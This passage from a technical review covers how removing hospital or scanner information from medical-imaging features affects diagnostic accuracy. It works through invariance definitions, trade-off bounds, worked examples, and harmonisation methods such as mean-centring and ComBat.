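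Like the same-patient test, a direct check of same-patient invariance requires images of the same patient or specimen from both sites. Even then, the features will rarely match exactly, because two scans from the same machine differ slightly. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that without repeat images, a developer can test only for statistical patterns that same-patient invariance would produce. Finding those patterns doesn't prove that the features are invariant in this sense.

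### When one hospital's cancers are more advanced

Class-conditional invariance allows cancer to be more common at one hospital than another, but it can remove diagnostic signal when the cancers themselves differ between hospitals.

Suppose A is a referral centre where 80 of 100 cancer patients have advanced tumours, and B is a local hospital where 20 of 100 do. An encoder produces a severity feature that is high for advanced tumours and low for early ones. Class-conditional invariance requires the same share of high values among cancer patients at both hospitals, say half. At A, 30 patients with advanced tumours must receive low values, and at B, 30 patients with early tumours must receive high ones. All the patients with low values at B now have early tumours, but 60% of those with low values at A have advanced tumours.

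To do this, the network has to identify the hospital, because it must give similar tumours different feature values at different hospitals. A network that does not use the hospital can satisfy the requirement only by removing all information about severity from the features. In both cases, patients of different severity end up with similar features.

A test of cancer detection might not reveal the loss, because in this example the features could still separate every cancer from every healthy patient, with an AUC of 1. The loss would appear when someone used the features to grade the tumour, predict survival, or produce a risk score that should be less certain about early disease. Recording the stage and matching patients within each stage would solve the problem for stage, but not for unrecorded subtypes.

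A scanner difference can also cancel out a severity difference, so that class-conditional invariance holds by coincidence. Mahajan and colleagues constructed such a case, which is easy to adapt to hospitals. In the hospital version, a patient has the disease if some true measurement is zero or more, and each scanner adds its own constant to that measurement.

| | Scanner adds | True value, diseased | True value, healthy | Scanned value, diseased | Scanned value, healthy |
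|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training hospital 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New hospital | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

If values are spread evenly over each range, the scanned values satisfy class-conditional invariance at the training hospitals, and a cut-off of 1.5 classifies everyone there correctly. At the new hospital, the same cut-off misses three quarters of the diseased patients, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. Subtracting each scanner's constant would give perfect accuracy at all three hospitals, but the corrected values would violate class-conditional invariance.

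### From demographic groups to hospitals

The severity argument comes from a debate about fairness. Some researchers have proposed training networks so that their features don't reveal a patient's age, sex or race. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argued against this in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, and most of their premises also apply to hospitals.

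1. If the features have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, provided the classifier sees nothing else and uses one threshold for everybody. This is a mathematical fact and applies to hospitals. In practice a hospital can also set its own threshold, which is easier to defend than a separate threshold for each race.
2. Some diseases are more common in some groups, as breast cancer is in women. Equal rates of positive predictions must then be wrong for at least one group, by an amount that has a known lower limit. Prevalence usually differs between hospitals too, although part of the recorded difference may come from labelling.
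3. Class-conditional invariance copes with unequal prevalence, but it generally prevents a risk score from being calibrated in every group. This holds for hospitals: of the patients who receive a given score, more will have the disease where the disease is more common. Each hospital could recalibrate the score if it had enough diagnoses of its own.
4. One diagnosis covers many subtypes and severities, and their mix differs between groups. This applies at least as strongly to hospitals, because doctors refer patients according to how ill they are.
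5. Some groups' images are harder to read, for example because breast tissue obscures the lungs, and predictions for them should be less confident. Matching the features removes that difference. The premise carries over even when the cause is purely technical, since a network ought to be less sure of itself on a blurry scanner.
6. Nobody can say exactly what the same patient would look like with a different sex, because torso shape, organ size and the disease itself might all change. This premise mostly fails for hospitals. A second hospital can scan the same patient, and the unclear cases are choices like the use of a portable machine.
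7. Diagnoses are available from every group during training. Developers often want invariance precisely because they have no diagnoses from the hospital where the model will be used, and Petersen and colleagues accept that it can help in that situation.

The case against marginal and class-conditional invariance therefore largely survives the move to hospitals, while the objection to same-patient invariance mostly doesn't.

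Petersen and colleagues ran no experiments on diagnostic models, but Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) did, in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* In one experiment, they took chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, left out half of the women with fluid in the lungs to create a difference in prevalence, and trained networks to hide the patient's sex. Diagnostic AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 under either marginal or class-conditional training, but calibration got worse. The gap between the sexes in calibration error, the difference between average predicted risk and the actual rate, rose from 1 percentage point to 10 with marginal training and 7 with class-conditional training.

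A probe could still predict sex from those networks' features with an AUC of about 0.6 (down from 0.98), so the small loss of AUC on the main task doesn't show that the loss would stay small under complete invariance. On five non-medical datasets, marginal training reduced the probe's AUC to 0.52–0.58 and lowered main-task AUC by 0.07 to 0.19. Class-conditional training lowered main-task AUC by at most 0.03.

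Parikh and colleagues also prove that features with marginal invariance generally lose it when a disease becomes more common at one hospital, as pneumonia might in winter, even if the network is unchanged. Class-conditional invariance holds as long as images of patients with the same diagnosis look the same as before.

### Features, predictions and a new hospital

If a classifier sees only features that contain no site information, its predictions cannot contain any either. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation can add information about the site that was missing from its input. *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization* (2019) applies the same theorem to images, since brain scans rebuilt from features that contain little information about the original scanner will also contain little information about it.

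The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose *z* has two entries, one for the disease and one for the make of the scanner. A site probe will identify the scanner perfectly, but a linear classifier with zero weight on the second entry doesn't use it. That may be good enough for a single finished product, but it is less reassuring for a foundation model, because the next person to train a classifier on its features may get a nonzero weight on that entry.

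None of the three kinds of invariance guarantees good performance, because an encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image satisfies all three definitions and can't diagnose anything. For same-patient invariance, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor at the training hospitals is also the best invariant predictor at the new one, if the disease shapes the image, overall prevalence stays the same, and only the non-causal association between site and diagnosis changes. A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better.

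In experiments, making the hospital harder to identify from image features has not always improved performance at other hospitals. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, trained an encoder on unlabelled X-rays from two collections, with and without a penalty for revealing which collection an image came from. The penalty cut a site probe's accuracy from 98.9% to 85.0%. On a third collection, the average AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.780 to 0.724, but results varied so much across three training runs that the fall may be due to chance. For stomach slides, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that subtracting each hospital's average features reduced a site classifier's accuracy from 91% to 71%. A stronger correction reduced it to below 59%,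 close to the 52% achieved by always guessing the largest group, but did not further improve slide classification.

The cause of the difference also matters. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, biased medical training sets in three ways and tested on unaltered data. Hiding the patient's group improved accuracy for the affected group when they had corrupted that group's images, which resembles a scanner difference, and when the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when they had changed the prevalence or the labels.

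### Why stable features may not be enough

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that even a sound set of invariant features omits useful information. Their task is segmentation, in which a network outlines organs or tumours on 3D scans. They call features *stable* if a given feature value implies the same label probabilities in every setting, or *I*(*Y*; *S* | *Z*) = 0. This swaps the roles of label and features in class-conditional invariance. Stability, too, can fail when prevalence differs between hospitals.

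Write *H* for the uncertainty that remains about the label. With stable features alone, *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the same at every hospital, and no predictor can do better than that. The raw image *X* contains further clues whose meaning varies between hospitals. If those clues are informative at hospital *s*, then

*H*<sub>s</sub>(*Y* | *Z*, *X*) < *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

so the best predictor for that hospital uses both. The inequality follows almost directly from the assumption that the extra clues are informative. It also concerns the best predictor for each hospital separately, and a network trained elsewhere may have learned the wrong meaning for the clues. Whether the image helps in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

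Diaz and colleagues gave a network both the image and features that change little between scanners, taken from a foundation model called anatomix. With ordinary training, the network relied heavily on the image. To counter this, they randomly blanked some of the inputs during training, so that the network also had to learn from the stable features. On validation scans from each of six datasets, the combination beat the features alone by 0.5 to 5.9 points on the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 100. For prostate MRI from different hospitals, the combination scored 87.2 and the features alone 83.7.

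That comparison slightly favors the method, because the researchers chose the best blanking rate on the same scans. The prostate advantage also nearly disappeared with features from another foundation model (88.1 against 87.8), so the amount of information that invariant features leave out depends on the encoder. On prostate test scans from unseen hospitals, the combination scored 84.7, compared with 83.0 for a network given only the image.

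## When complete invariance must cost accuracy

Some loss of accuracy follows from arithmetic, regardless of the network or removal method. The simplest case has two hospitals, one disease, and marginally invariant features.

### Two hospitals with different rates of disease

Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have the disease. A classifier uses only the features and applies the same cut-off to every patient. Because the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier labels the same share *q* of patients as diseased at each.

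At a hospital where the true share is π, let *m* be the share of all patients who have the disease but are missed, and *f* the share who are healthy but called diseased. Then *q* = π − *m* + *f*, and the error rate is

*e* = *m* + *f* ≥ |*f* − *m*| = |*q* − π|

The distances from any number *q* to 0.1 and to 0.5 add up to at least 0.4, so

*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ |*q* − 0.1| + |*q* − 0.5| ≥ 0.4

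The error rates at the two hospitals sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 20% or more. This holds regardless of image quality, even where the images would have allowed perfect diagnosis. A perfect classifier would call 10% of patients diseased at A and 50% at B, but marginal invariance requires the same percentage at both.

One feature that achieves this minimum is a patient's percentile when the patients within each hospital are ranked from healthiest to most diseased. Percentiles are spread evenly at every hospital, so the feature has marginal invariance. The lowest 50% of patients are healthy at both hospitals, and the top 10% are diseased at both. The 40% in between are healthy at A and diseased at B, so any decision about them is wrong at one of the two hospitals.

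In the same example, nobody gets a wrong diagnosis if hospital A sets its cut-off at the 90th percentile and B sets its at the 50th. The 40-point minimum applies only to classifiers that treat a given feature value the same way at every hospital. Each hospital can use its own cut-off only if it knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients, and a newly joined hospital may not know this.

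The percentile feature also depends on an encoder that can identify the hospital, since it ranks each patient against others from the same hospital. If the features also have class-conditional invariance, they carry no information about the disease, because prevalence differs between hospitals. The best shared rule is then to classify every patient as healthy, and its error rates sum to 60 percentage points.

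High overall accuracy can hide poor performance at a smaller hospital. If hospital A has 9,000 patients and hospital B has 1,000, a classifier that labels 10% of patients at each hospital as diseased can be right about everyone at A but miss 400 of the 500 diseased patients at B (80%). Its overall accuracy would still be 96%.

### The general bounds

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general form of this result for demographic groups. If a classifier labels the same share of each of two groups positive, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference in prevalence between the groups.

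A related bound is the work of Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They considered a source site with labelled images and a target site without labels. With ε<sub>S</sub> and ε<sub>T</sub> for the error rates at the two sites,

ε<sub>S</sub> + ε<sub>T</sub> ≥ ½ ( *d*(*Y*<sub>S</sub>, *Y*<sub>T</sub>) − *d*(*Z*<sub>S</sub>, *Z*<sub>T</sub>) )²

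Here *d*(*Y*<sub>S</sub>, *Y*<sub>T</sub>) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the sites' distributions of diagnoses, and *d*(*Z*<sub>S</sub>, *Z*<sub>T</sub>) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between their distributions of features. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure in bits how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

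At prevalences of 10% and 50%, the distance between the two distributions of diagnoses is 0.38. If the features are identically distributed, the lower bound on error is then about 7 percentage points, far below the 40 points given by the simpler argument. When the prevalences are equal, the bound is zero.

Matching the features can reduce accuracy even when the bound is zero, as Zhao and colleagues showed with a constructed example. In a hospital version, a feature runs from −1 to 0 at A, where patients above −0.5 have the disease, and from 1 to 2 at B, where patients below 1.5 have it. Half the patients at each hospital are diseased, and calling a patient diseased when the feature is between −0.5 and 1.5 diagnoses everybody correctly. Subtracting each hospital's average makes the two distributions match perfectly, but the upper half is then diseased at A and the lower half at B. Any classifier's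 error rates at the two hospitals now sum to 100%, so the better it does at one, the worse it does at the other.

The third bound, from Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, concerns information instead of error rates. It assumes that the image determines both the diagnosis and the site. Among features that contain no information about the site, the most that any can retain about the diagnosis is

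max *I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − Δ · *H*(*S*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about a patient's diagnosis before anyone looks at the image, *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about which site the patient came from, and Δ is the difference in prevalence. The term Δ · *H*(*S*) is also the lowest possible average cross-entropy loss, the penalty that networks usually minimise in training.

With two hospitals of equal size and prevalences of 10% and 50%, *H*(*Y*) is 0.88 bits, *H*(*S*) is 1 bit and Δ is 0.4, so invariant features can retain at most 0.48 bits about the diagnosis. The percentile feature reaches this limit. It determines the diagnosis in the top and bottom groups but leaves one bit of uncertainty for each patient in the 40% between them. If hospital A has 90% of the patients, *H*(*S*) falls to 0.47 bits and the minimum loss falls to 0.19 bits. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a classifier can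 then achieve invariance by making its errors at the smaller hospital.

In a footnote, they describe Δ · *H*(*S*) as an additional loss even where perfect diagnosis is impossible. That can't be right in general. If the images revealed only the hospital, a classifier that used it would have a loss of 0.73 bits in the equal-sized example, and one that didn't would have a loss of 0.88 bits. Invariance would therefore add 0.15 bits of loss, not 0.4.

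These results concern the hospitals' combined errors and don't predict which hospital will lose accuracy. They also don't imply any loss when prevalence is the same everywhere. If hospitals see comparable patients, and their equipment changes how the disease looks without hiding it, an encoder can in principle remove all information about the hospital and keep all the diagnostic signal.

### Why partial removal can be cheap

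The strict results assume that the hospital is completely undetectable. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for a classifier that calls different shares of patients diseased, *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>:

*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ |π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>| − |*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>|

If a classifier calls 15% of patients diseased at hospital A and 45% at hospital B, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 10 percentage points, compared with 40 if it calls the same share diseased at both. If it calls 10% and 50% diseased, matching the true rates, the minimum is zero, but it could still call the wrong patients diseased.

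The same reasoning gives the accuracy a site probe should still reach after a good correction. With equal numbers of images from A and B, a probe given only the correct diagnosis can guess B for diseased patients and A for healthy ones. It will be right for 90% of the patients at A and 50% at B, or 70% overall. If the best possible probe scores below 70%, the features can no longer support a perfect diagnosis with a shared rule. Zhao and colleagues show that features that retain the whole diagnosis must contain at least *I*(*S*; *Y*) bits of information about the site. Here that is 0.15 of the 1 bit needed to identify the hospital.

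The unavoidable amount of hospital information in the features grows with the number of diseases. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups in which the prevalence of many labels differed, and found that the correct labels identified the group more reliably as the number of labels increased. For example, if ten independent diseases each affect 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, the ten correct diagnoses identify the hospital about 94% of the time. This matters for foundation models, whose features have to serve many diagnostic tasks.

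Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, worked out how much predictive signal partly invariant features can keep. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their bound limits the gap between sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the classifier finds) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients it calls diseased):

sensitivity − false-alarm rate ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>|

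Here ε is the difference between hospitals in the share of patients called diseased, and ρ is the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If the developers of the 10%/50% classifier limit ε and ρ to 5 percentage points each, the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.25. Such a classifier might detect 35% of diseased patients while giving false alarms for 10% of healthy ones. If the developers instead require sensitivity and false-alarm rate to be the same at both hospitals but let the shares called diseased differ by 40 points, the bound permits perfect diagnosis. Some methods allow for unequal prevalence for this reason.

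In practice, the first gains in invariance can come with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict from US census records whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They then added a penalty for features that revealed the person's sex, and increased its weight.

| Weight of the penalty | Difference in positive predictions (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) |
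|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 |

Most of the difference disappeared while error rose by two points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 6.5 points of error and removed almost none of the remaining difference. The theorem doesn't explain that increase, since complete equality would force only 19.7 points of error and the original network's error was already higher. The training itself probably caused it.

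Zhao and colleagues used the same records, and their measurements also suggest that the theoretical limit was not the main obstacle. Features with no information about sex could have held up to 0.628 bits about income, but an ordinary network's features held only 0.216. A diagnostic network that already makes many mistakes may likewise be far from the point where complete invariance must reduce its accuracy.

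### When the next hospital is different

Jones and colleagues also proved a limit that isn't confined to differences in prevalence. They call the removal of group information *effective* if an ordinarily trained network would have kept that information, and *harmless* if the remaining features predict the label as well as the full image does. Removal can't be both effective and harmless when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

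The proof assumes that an ordinary network keeps information about the group only when that information helps predict the label. Any group information left to remove was therefore useful in training, and would have been equally useful on test data of the same kind. The result covers differences between groups in how common the disease is, how it looks, and how doctors record it.

The assumption doesn't suit foundation models. Their pretraining uses no diagnoses, so they keep the marks of a scanner whether or not those marks help predict anything. Removing useless marks can be effective and harmless, and may even help a classifier trained on few patients, which could otherwise mistake a chance pattern among scanners for a sign of disease.

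The theorem also leaves out the case that developers usually care about, in which the association between hospital and disease does not hold at a new hospital. Suppose a classifier has learned that B's scanner is associated with a 50% risk, and a third hospital buys the same scanner but has a prevalence of 10%. Traces of the scanner in the images would then raise the risk estimates for the third hospital's patients without justification. Removing those traces would make the classifier less accurate at A and B but more accurate at the third hospital. In the Dutch lymph node experiment, where the test images reversed the association between hospital and tumour, nearly any loss from removing hospital information would have been worth accepting.

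Invariance alone doesn't guarantee accuracy at the new hospital. Zhao and colleagues proved that the error there is at most the sum of three terms: the error at the original hospital, the distance between the two hospitals' feature distributions, and the disagreement between their best diagnostic rules. Matching the distributions reduces the second term but can increase the third, as it did when subtracting averages made the features of A's diseased patients overlap with those of B's healthy ones.

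If the matching extends to the new hospital, the bounds on unequal prevalence apply there too. A classifier that labels 30% of patients as diseased at every hospital has an error rate of at least 25% at a hospital where 5% are diseased.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three public collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. They trained a network on one collection while penalising features that revealed which collection an image came from. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target collection rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations, and then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The theory predicts this decline, but ordinary overfitting to the source collection could produce the same curve.

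### The worst scanner

Prevalence is not the only reason why invariance can be costly. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, argue that an invariant predictor can use no more information than the least informative scanner provides. Their first proposition assumes that the features contain no information about the site, *I*(*Z*; *S*) = 0, and that the disease is equally common everywhere, *I*(*S*; *Y*) = 0. It then limits the information that the prediction *Ŷ* contains about the diagnosis:

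*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ min<sub>s</sub> *I*(*Y*; *X* | *S* = *s*)

The right-hand side is the amount of information that images *X* from the worst site contain about the diagnosis. If one scanner produces mostly noise, the proposition implies that predictions will be no better than if every scanner did.

The proposition is false as stated. The proof begins correctly with *I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*), because a prediction can't contain more information about *Y* than the features it comes from. Moyer and Golland then claim that the features are equally informative at every site. They replace *p*(*z* | *s*) with *p*(*z*) and *p*(*z* | *y*, *s*) with *p*(*z* | *y*), and justify both steps by invariance. The first replacement follows from *I*(*Z*; *S*) = 0, but the second requires class-conditional invariance.

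The proposition has a simple counterexample. Suppose sites A and B have equally many patients, and each patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. At A the image shows the diagnosis perfectly, so the feature *z* equals the diagnosis *y*. At B the scanner produces only noise, so *z* is a coin flip unrelated to *y*. Both assumptions of the proposition hold because *z* is 1 for half the patients at each site. B's images contain no information about the disease, so the proposition implies that the prediction can't contain any either. But *z* matches the diagnosis for everyone at A and half the patients at B, or 75% overall, which amounts to 0.19 bits of information.

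The claim does hold if class-conditional invariance replaces marginal invariance. With *p*(*z* | *y*, *s*) = *p*(*z* | *y*) and equal prevalence, the joint distribution of diagnosis and features is the same at every site:

*p*(*y*, *z* | *s*) = *p*(*y* | *s*) · *p*(*z* | *y*, *s*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*z* | *y*) = *p*(*y*, *z*)

The features are then equally informative everywhere. Since they can't contain more information than the images they come from, for every site *s*

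*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *S* = *s*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *S* = *s*)

This includes the worst site, which proves the claim. In the coin example, A's features would have to become as noisy as B's.

Moyer and Golland conjecture that something similar holds when prevalence differs, and it does for sensitivity and false-alarm rates. Under class-conditional invariance, a classifier with a shared cut-off has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate at every site, however common the disease is. The images at the worst site therefore limit how good these rates, and the AUC, can be at every site. Same-patient invariance has a similar effect, because a feature that stays the same whichever scanner made the image can't contain details that only the better scanner records.

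Marginal invariance avoids the limit but does not help patients at B. Their predictions are random, and a site probe would not detect this because the share of positive results is the same as at A. Detecting the problem requires measuring diagnostic accuracy separately at each site.

The worst scanner reduces accuracy more if it loses signs of disease, such as small lesions, than if it merely records them differently. Developers can limit this loss of accuracy by leaving a very poor scanner out of the group whose features must match. Moyer and Golland still consider invariance useful for preventing a network from overfitting to the site, and they expect the best results somewhere between no constraint and complete invariance.

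### Diseases seen at only one hospital

A rare disease may appear in the training data from only one specialist centre. In their second proposition, Moyer and Golland show that features with marginal invariance can't predict such a disease accurately. If a classifier detected the disease and never raised a false alarm, every positive prediction would show that the patient came from that centre, so the features would contain information about the site.

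The argument at the start of this section also gives a minimum false-positive rate. Suppose a share *r* of the centre's patients have the disease, and nobody at the other hospital does. To find a share *t* of the cases, the classifier must label at least *t* · *r* of the centre's patients as diseased. Complete invariance means it must label the same share as diseased at the other hospital, where every positive result is false. If 5% of the centre's patients have the disease, finding 80% of those cases means false positives for at least 4% of patients at the other hospital. That may be tolerable in a screening test, but if half the centre's patients have the disease, the minimum rises to 40%.

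When only one hospital has patients with a disease, class-conditional invariance doesn't force a loss of accuracy, because no other hospital has such patients for comparison. For the same reason, it doesn't stop a network from treating that hospital's scanner as a sign of the disease.

Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla named this the problem of domain-linked classes in a 2023 workshop paper and published an extended version, *Bringing Equity to Classification*, in 2025. For the extended version, they trained networks on lymph node images from four Dutch hospitals, keeping the tumour images from only one of them, and tested the networks on images from a fifth. They used small convolutional networks (ResNet-18), not foundation models.

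| Training | Tumour images recognised at the new hospital (%) | Healthy images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with tumours from all training hospitals | 80.6 | 99.6 |
| Ordinary, with tumours from one hospital | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| CORAL, tumours from one hospital | 54.9 | 99.9 |
| Transfer, tumours from one hospital | 58.7 | 99.9 |
| MIRO, tumours from one hospital | 22.4 | 100.0 |
| FOND, tumours from one hospital | 67.0 | 99.8 |

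The ordinary network recognised 96.2% of tumours in held-out images from the training hospitals, so a conventional test would not have revealed that it would miss half of them elsewhere. Kaai and colleagues tried 14 existing methods for making networks work at new sites. Six recognised more tumours than ordinary training did, and eight recognised fewer. The six included CORAL, which matches the averages and covariances of the features between sites. Invariance methods that remove only part of the hospital-specific variation therefore don't always make the problem worse.

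The researchers' own method, FOND, did best. During training it compares pairs of images and gives extra weight to two types of pair. It pulls together the features of images that share a diagnosis but come from different hospitals, and pushes apart the features of images that have different diagnoses but come from the same hospital. The second comparison is the useful one for the tumours, because healthy and diseased tissue from one hospital share its scanner and stains. A further penalty is meant to keep the network from doing much worse on diseases seen at one site than on those seen at several.

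The published accuracies come without error bars, and only one hospital served as the source of tumours, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. FOND's advantage also depends on having enough classes that appear at several sites. On VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs with five classes, FOND scored 72.1% on the single-site class when the other four were shared, against 51.8% for ordinary training. When only two classes were shared, FOND scored 48.0% on the single-site classes, slightly below the 50.7% for ordinary training.

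Including tumours from all the training hospitals raised recognition by 31 points, compared with 17 for the best method. The larger gain probably came from having more tumour images as well as more varied ones. Still, a developer whose cases of a disease all come from one centre has good reason to look for cases at a second.

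## Statistical correction of features, hospital by hospital

The simplest corrections adjust a network's features separately for each hospital, without retraining the network. Developers can therefore apply them to a foundation model with little computing. The arithmetic is also simple enough to show how removing hospital-specific variation can remove signs of disease.

### Subtracting each hospital's average

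Mean-centring computes the average of each feature over all of a hospital's images, then subtracts that average from the feature's value in each image. Every hospital then has an average of zero on every feature. If the hospitals see comparable patients, their averages differ only because of equipment, and centring removes only that difference.

Suppose a disease adds 10 units to a feature and hospital B's scanner adds 5. At hospital A 20% of patients have the disease, and at B 80% do. If the feature is 0 for a healthy patient at A, its average is 2 at A and 13 at B, where the disease accounts for 8 units and the scanner for 5. Centring each hospital's values on their own average removes the whole 11-unit difference, of which 5 units come from the scanner and 6 from the difference in disease prevalence.

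| | Healthy, A | Diseased, A | Healthy, B | Diseased, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| After subtracting each hospital's average | −2 | 8 | −8 | 2 |
| After subtracting only the scanner's 5 units | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Before the correction, patients at B read 5 units higher than equally ill patients at A. Afterwards they read 6 units lower.

Those 6 units are the effect of the disease (10) times the difference in prevalence (0.6), regardless of the scanner. If B's scanner had added 30 units, centring would have cut the gap between equally ill patients from 30 units to 6. Centring is therefore more likely to help when scanners differ a lot and patients differ little. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) give the general formula in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, where centring subtracts the batch's average disease effect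 from each patient's value. They add that with three or more groups of patients, centring can even create differences between groups that are alike.

If readings vary around the values in the table with a standard deviation of 5, the best shared cut-off misclassifies 28.7% of patients after centring and 15.9% after an exact correction for the scanner. Without correction it misclassifies only 11.5%, because the 5-unit difference between scanners helps identify the hospital where most patients are ill. That advantage would disappear at a third hospital with B's scanner and a patient mix like A's.

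None of these corrections changes the AUC within a single hospital. Subtracting the same number from everyone at B doesn't change the order of B's patients, so a test that scores each hospital separately can miss the damage.

### How ComBat works

Geneticists devised ComBat to combine batches of gene measurements, and it has become one of the most common ways to harmonise brain-imaging features. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Image harmonization*, set out its model. For patient *i* at site *s*, the value of feature *f* is

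*y*<sub>isf</sub> = α<sub>f</sub> + *x*<sub>i</sub> · β<sub>f</sub> + γ<sub>sf</sub> + δ<sub>sf</sub> *e*<sub>isf</sub>

Here α is the feature's overall mean. The covariates *x* are things known about the patient, such as age or diagnosis, and β holds their effects. The site adds γ to every reading and multiplies the remaining variation *e* by δ.

ComBat first estimates α and β for each feature by ordinary regression on the patients from all sites. What remains gives a rough γ and δ for each feature at each site. With few patients these rough estimates are unreliable, so ComBat also uses the site's other features. It assumes that the shifts at one site follow a normal distribution across features, and that the squared scale factors follow an inverse gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities. It then pulls each estimate towards what is typical for the site. With features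 in units of their standard deviation, the pooled shift is

γ* = ( *n* τ² γ̂ + δ² γ̄ ) / ( *n* τ² + δ² )

where *n* is the number of patients at the site, γ̂ is the rough estimate for this feature, γ̄ is the site's average shift over all features, and τ² is the variance of the shifts between features. If a feature appears to have shifted by 3 while the average shift is 1, with τ² = 0.25 and δ² = 1, ComBat settles on 2 when the site has four patients and on 2.8 when it has 36.

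The corrected value is

*y*\* = ( *y* − α̂ − *x* · β̂ − γ\* ) / δ\* + α̂ + *x* · β̂

ComBat subtracts the overall mean and the covariate effects, removes the site's shift and scale from what remains, and then adds the mean and covariate effects back.

Pooling makes noisy estimates more stable but does not correct for differences in case mix. Without the diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat removes the same 11 units from the gap between A and B as centring does, provided the hospitals are large. The scale term can also remove clinical information. Readings vary more at a hospital where half the patients are ill than at one where nearly everyone is healthy, and ComBat without the diagnosis would even out that difference.

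### Entering the diagnosis, and the patient who has none

Including the diagnosis as a covariate fixes this. The regression then estimates the effect of disease from the difference between diseased and healthy patients within each hospital, which is 10 units at both, and attributes only the remaining 5 units to B's scanner. Subtracting those 5 units gives the last row of the table above.

The formula is hard to apply to a new patient because it requires *x*, and the doctor doesn't yet know the diagnosis. How much this matters depends on the scale term, δ\*. If δ\* is 1, the covariate terms cancel and the corrected value is *y* − γ\*, so Hospital B could subtract 5 from a new patient's reading without knowing anything else about the patient. If B's scanner also doubles the spread of the readings, δ\* is 2 and the terms no longer cancel. With α̂ at 0, a reading of 15 then becomes 5 if the patient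 is entered as healthy and 10 if entered as diseased, so half of the disease effect comes from the diagnosis the user entered.

If a newly joined hospital has no diagnoses for its patients, nobody can tell how much of an 11-unit difference in averages comes from its scanner. Leaving diagnosis out of the correction for every hospital removes the need for this information but brings back the error of mean-centring.

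Some studies scan the same volunteers on several scanners within a short time, which would measure the 5 units directly. NeuroHarmony, one of the extensions that Hu and colleagues describe, uses measures of image quality to predict the correction for an unseen scanner.

### Test patients who influence their own correction

Harmonisation can also inflate test scores. In the milder form of this problem, researchers harmonise all their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test patients influence the correction. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, found that this made predictions of age from brain scans look better than they were. They list more than a dozen earlier studies that did the same. Their software estimates ComBat's parameters from the training patients alone and applies them unchanged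 to the test patients.

That precaution isn't enough if the correction still needs the test patients' diagnoses. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect with a version of ComBat that allows curved relationships with covariates such as age. They took 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy people from one site of the ADNI brain-scan collection, and 10 patients and 100 healthy people from another. They then repeated this with equal numbers of patients and healthy people at each site.

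| Treatment of the features | AUC, diagnosis linked to site | AUC, sites balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without the diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the test patients' true diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat on all data before splitting, with diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

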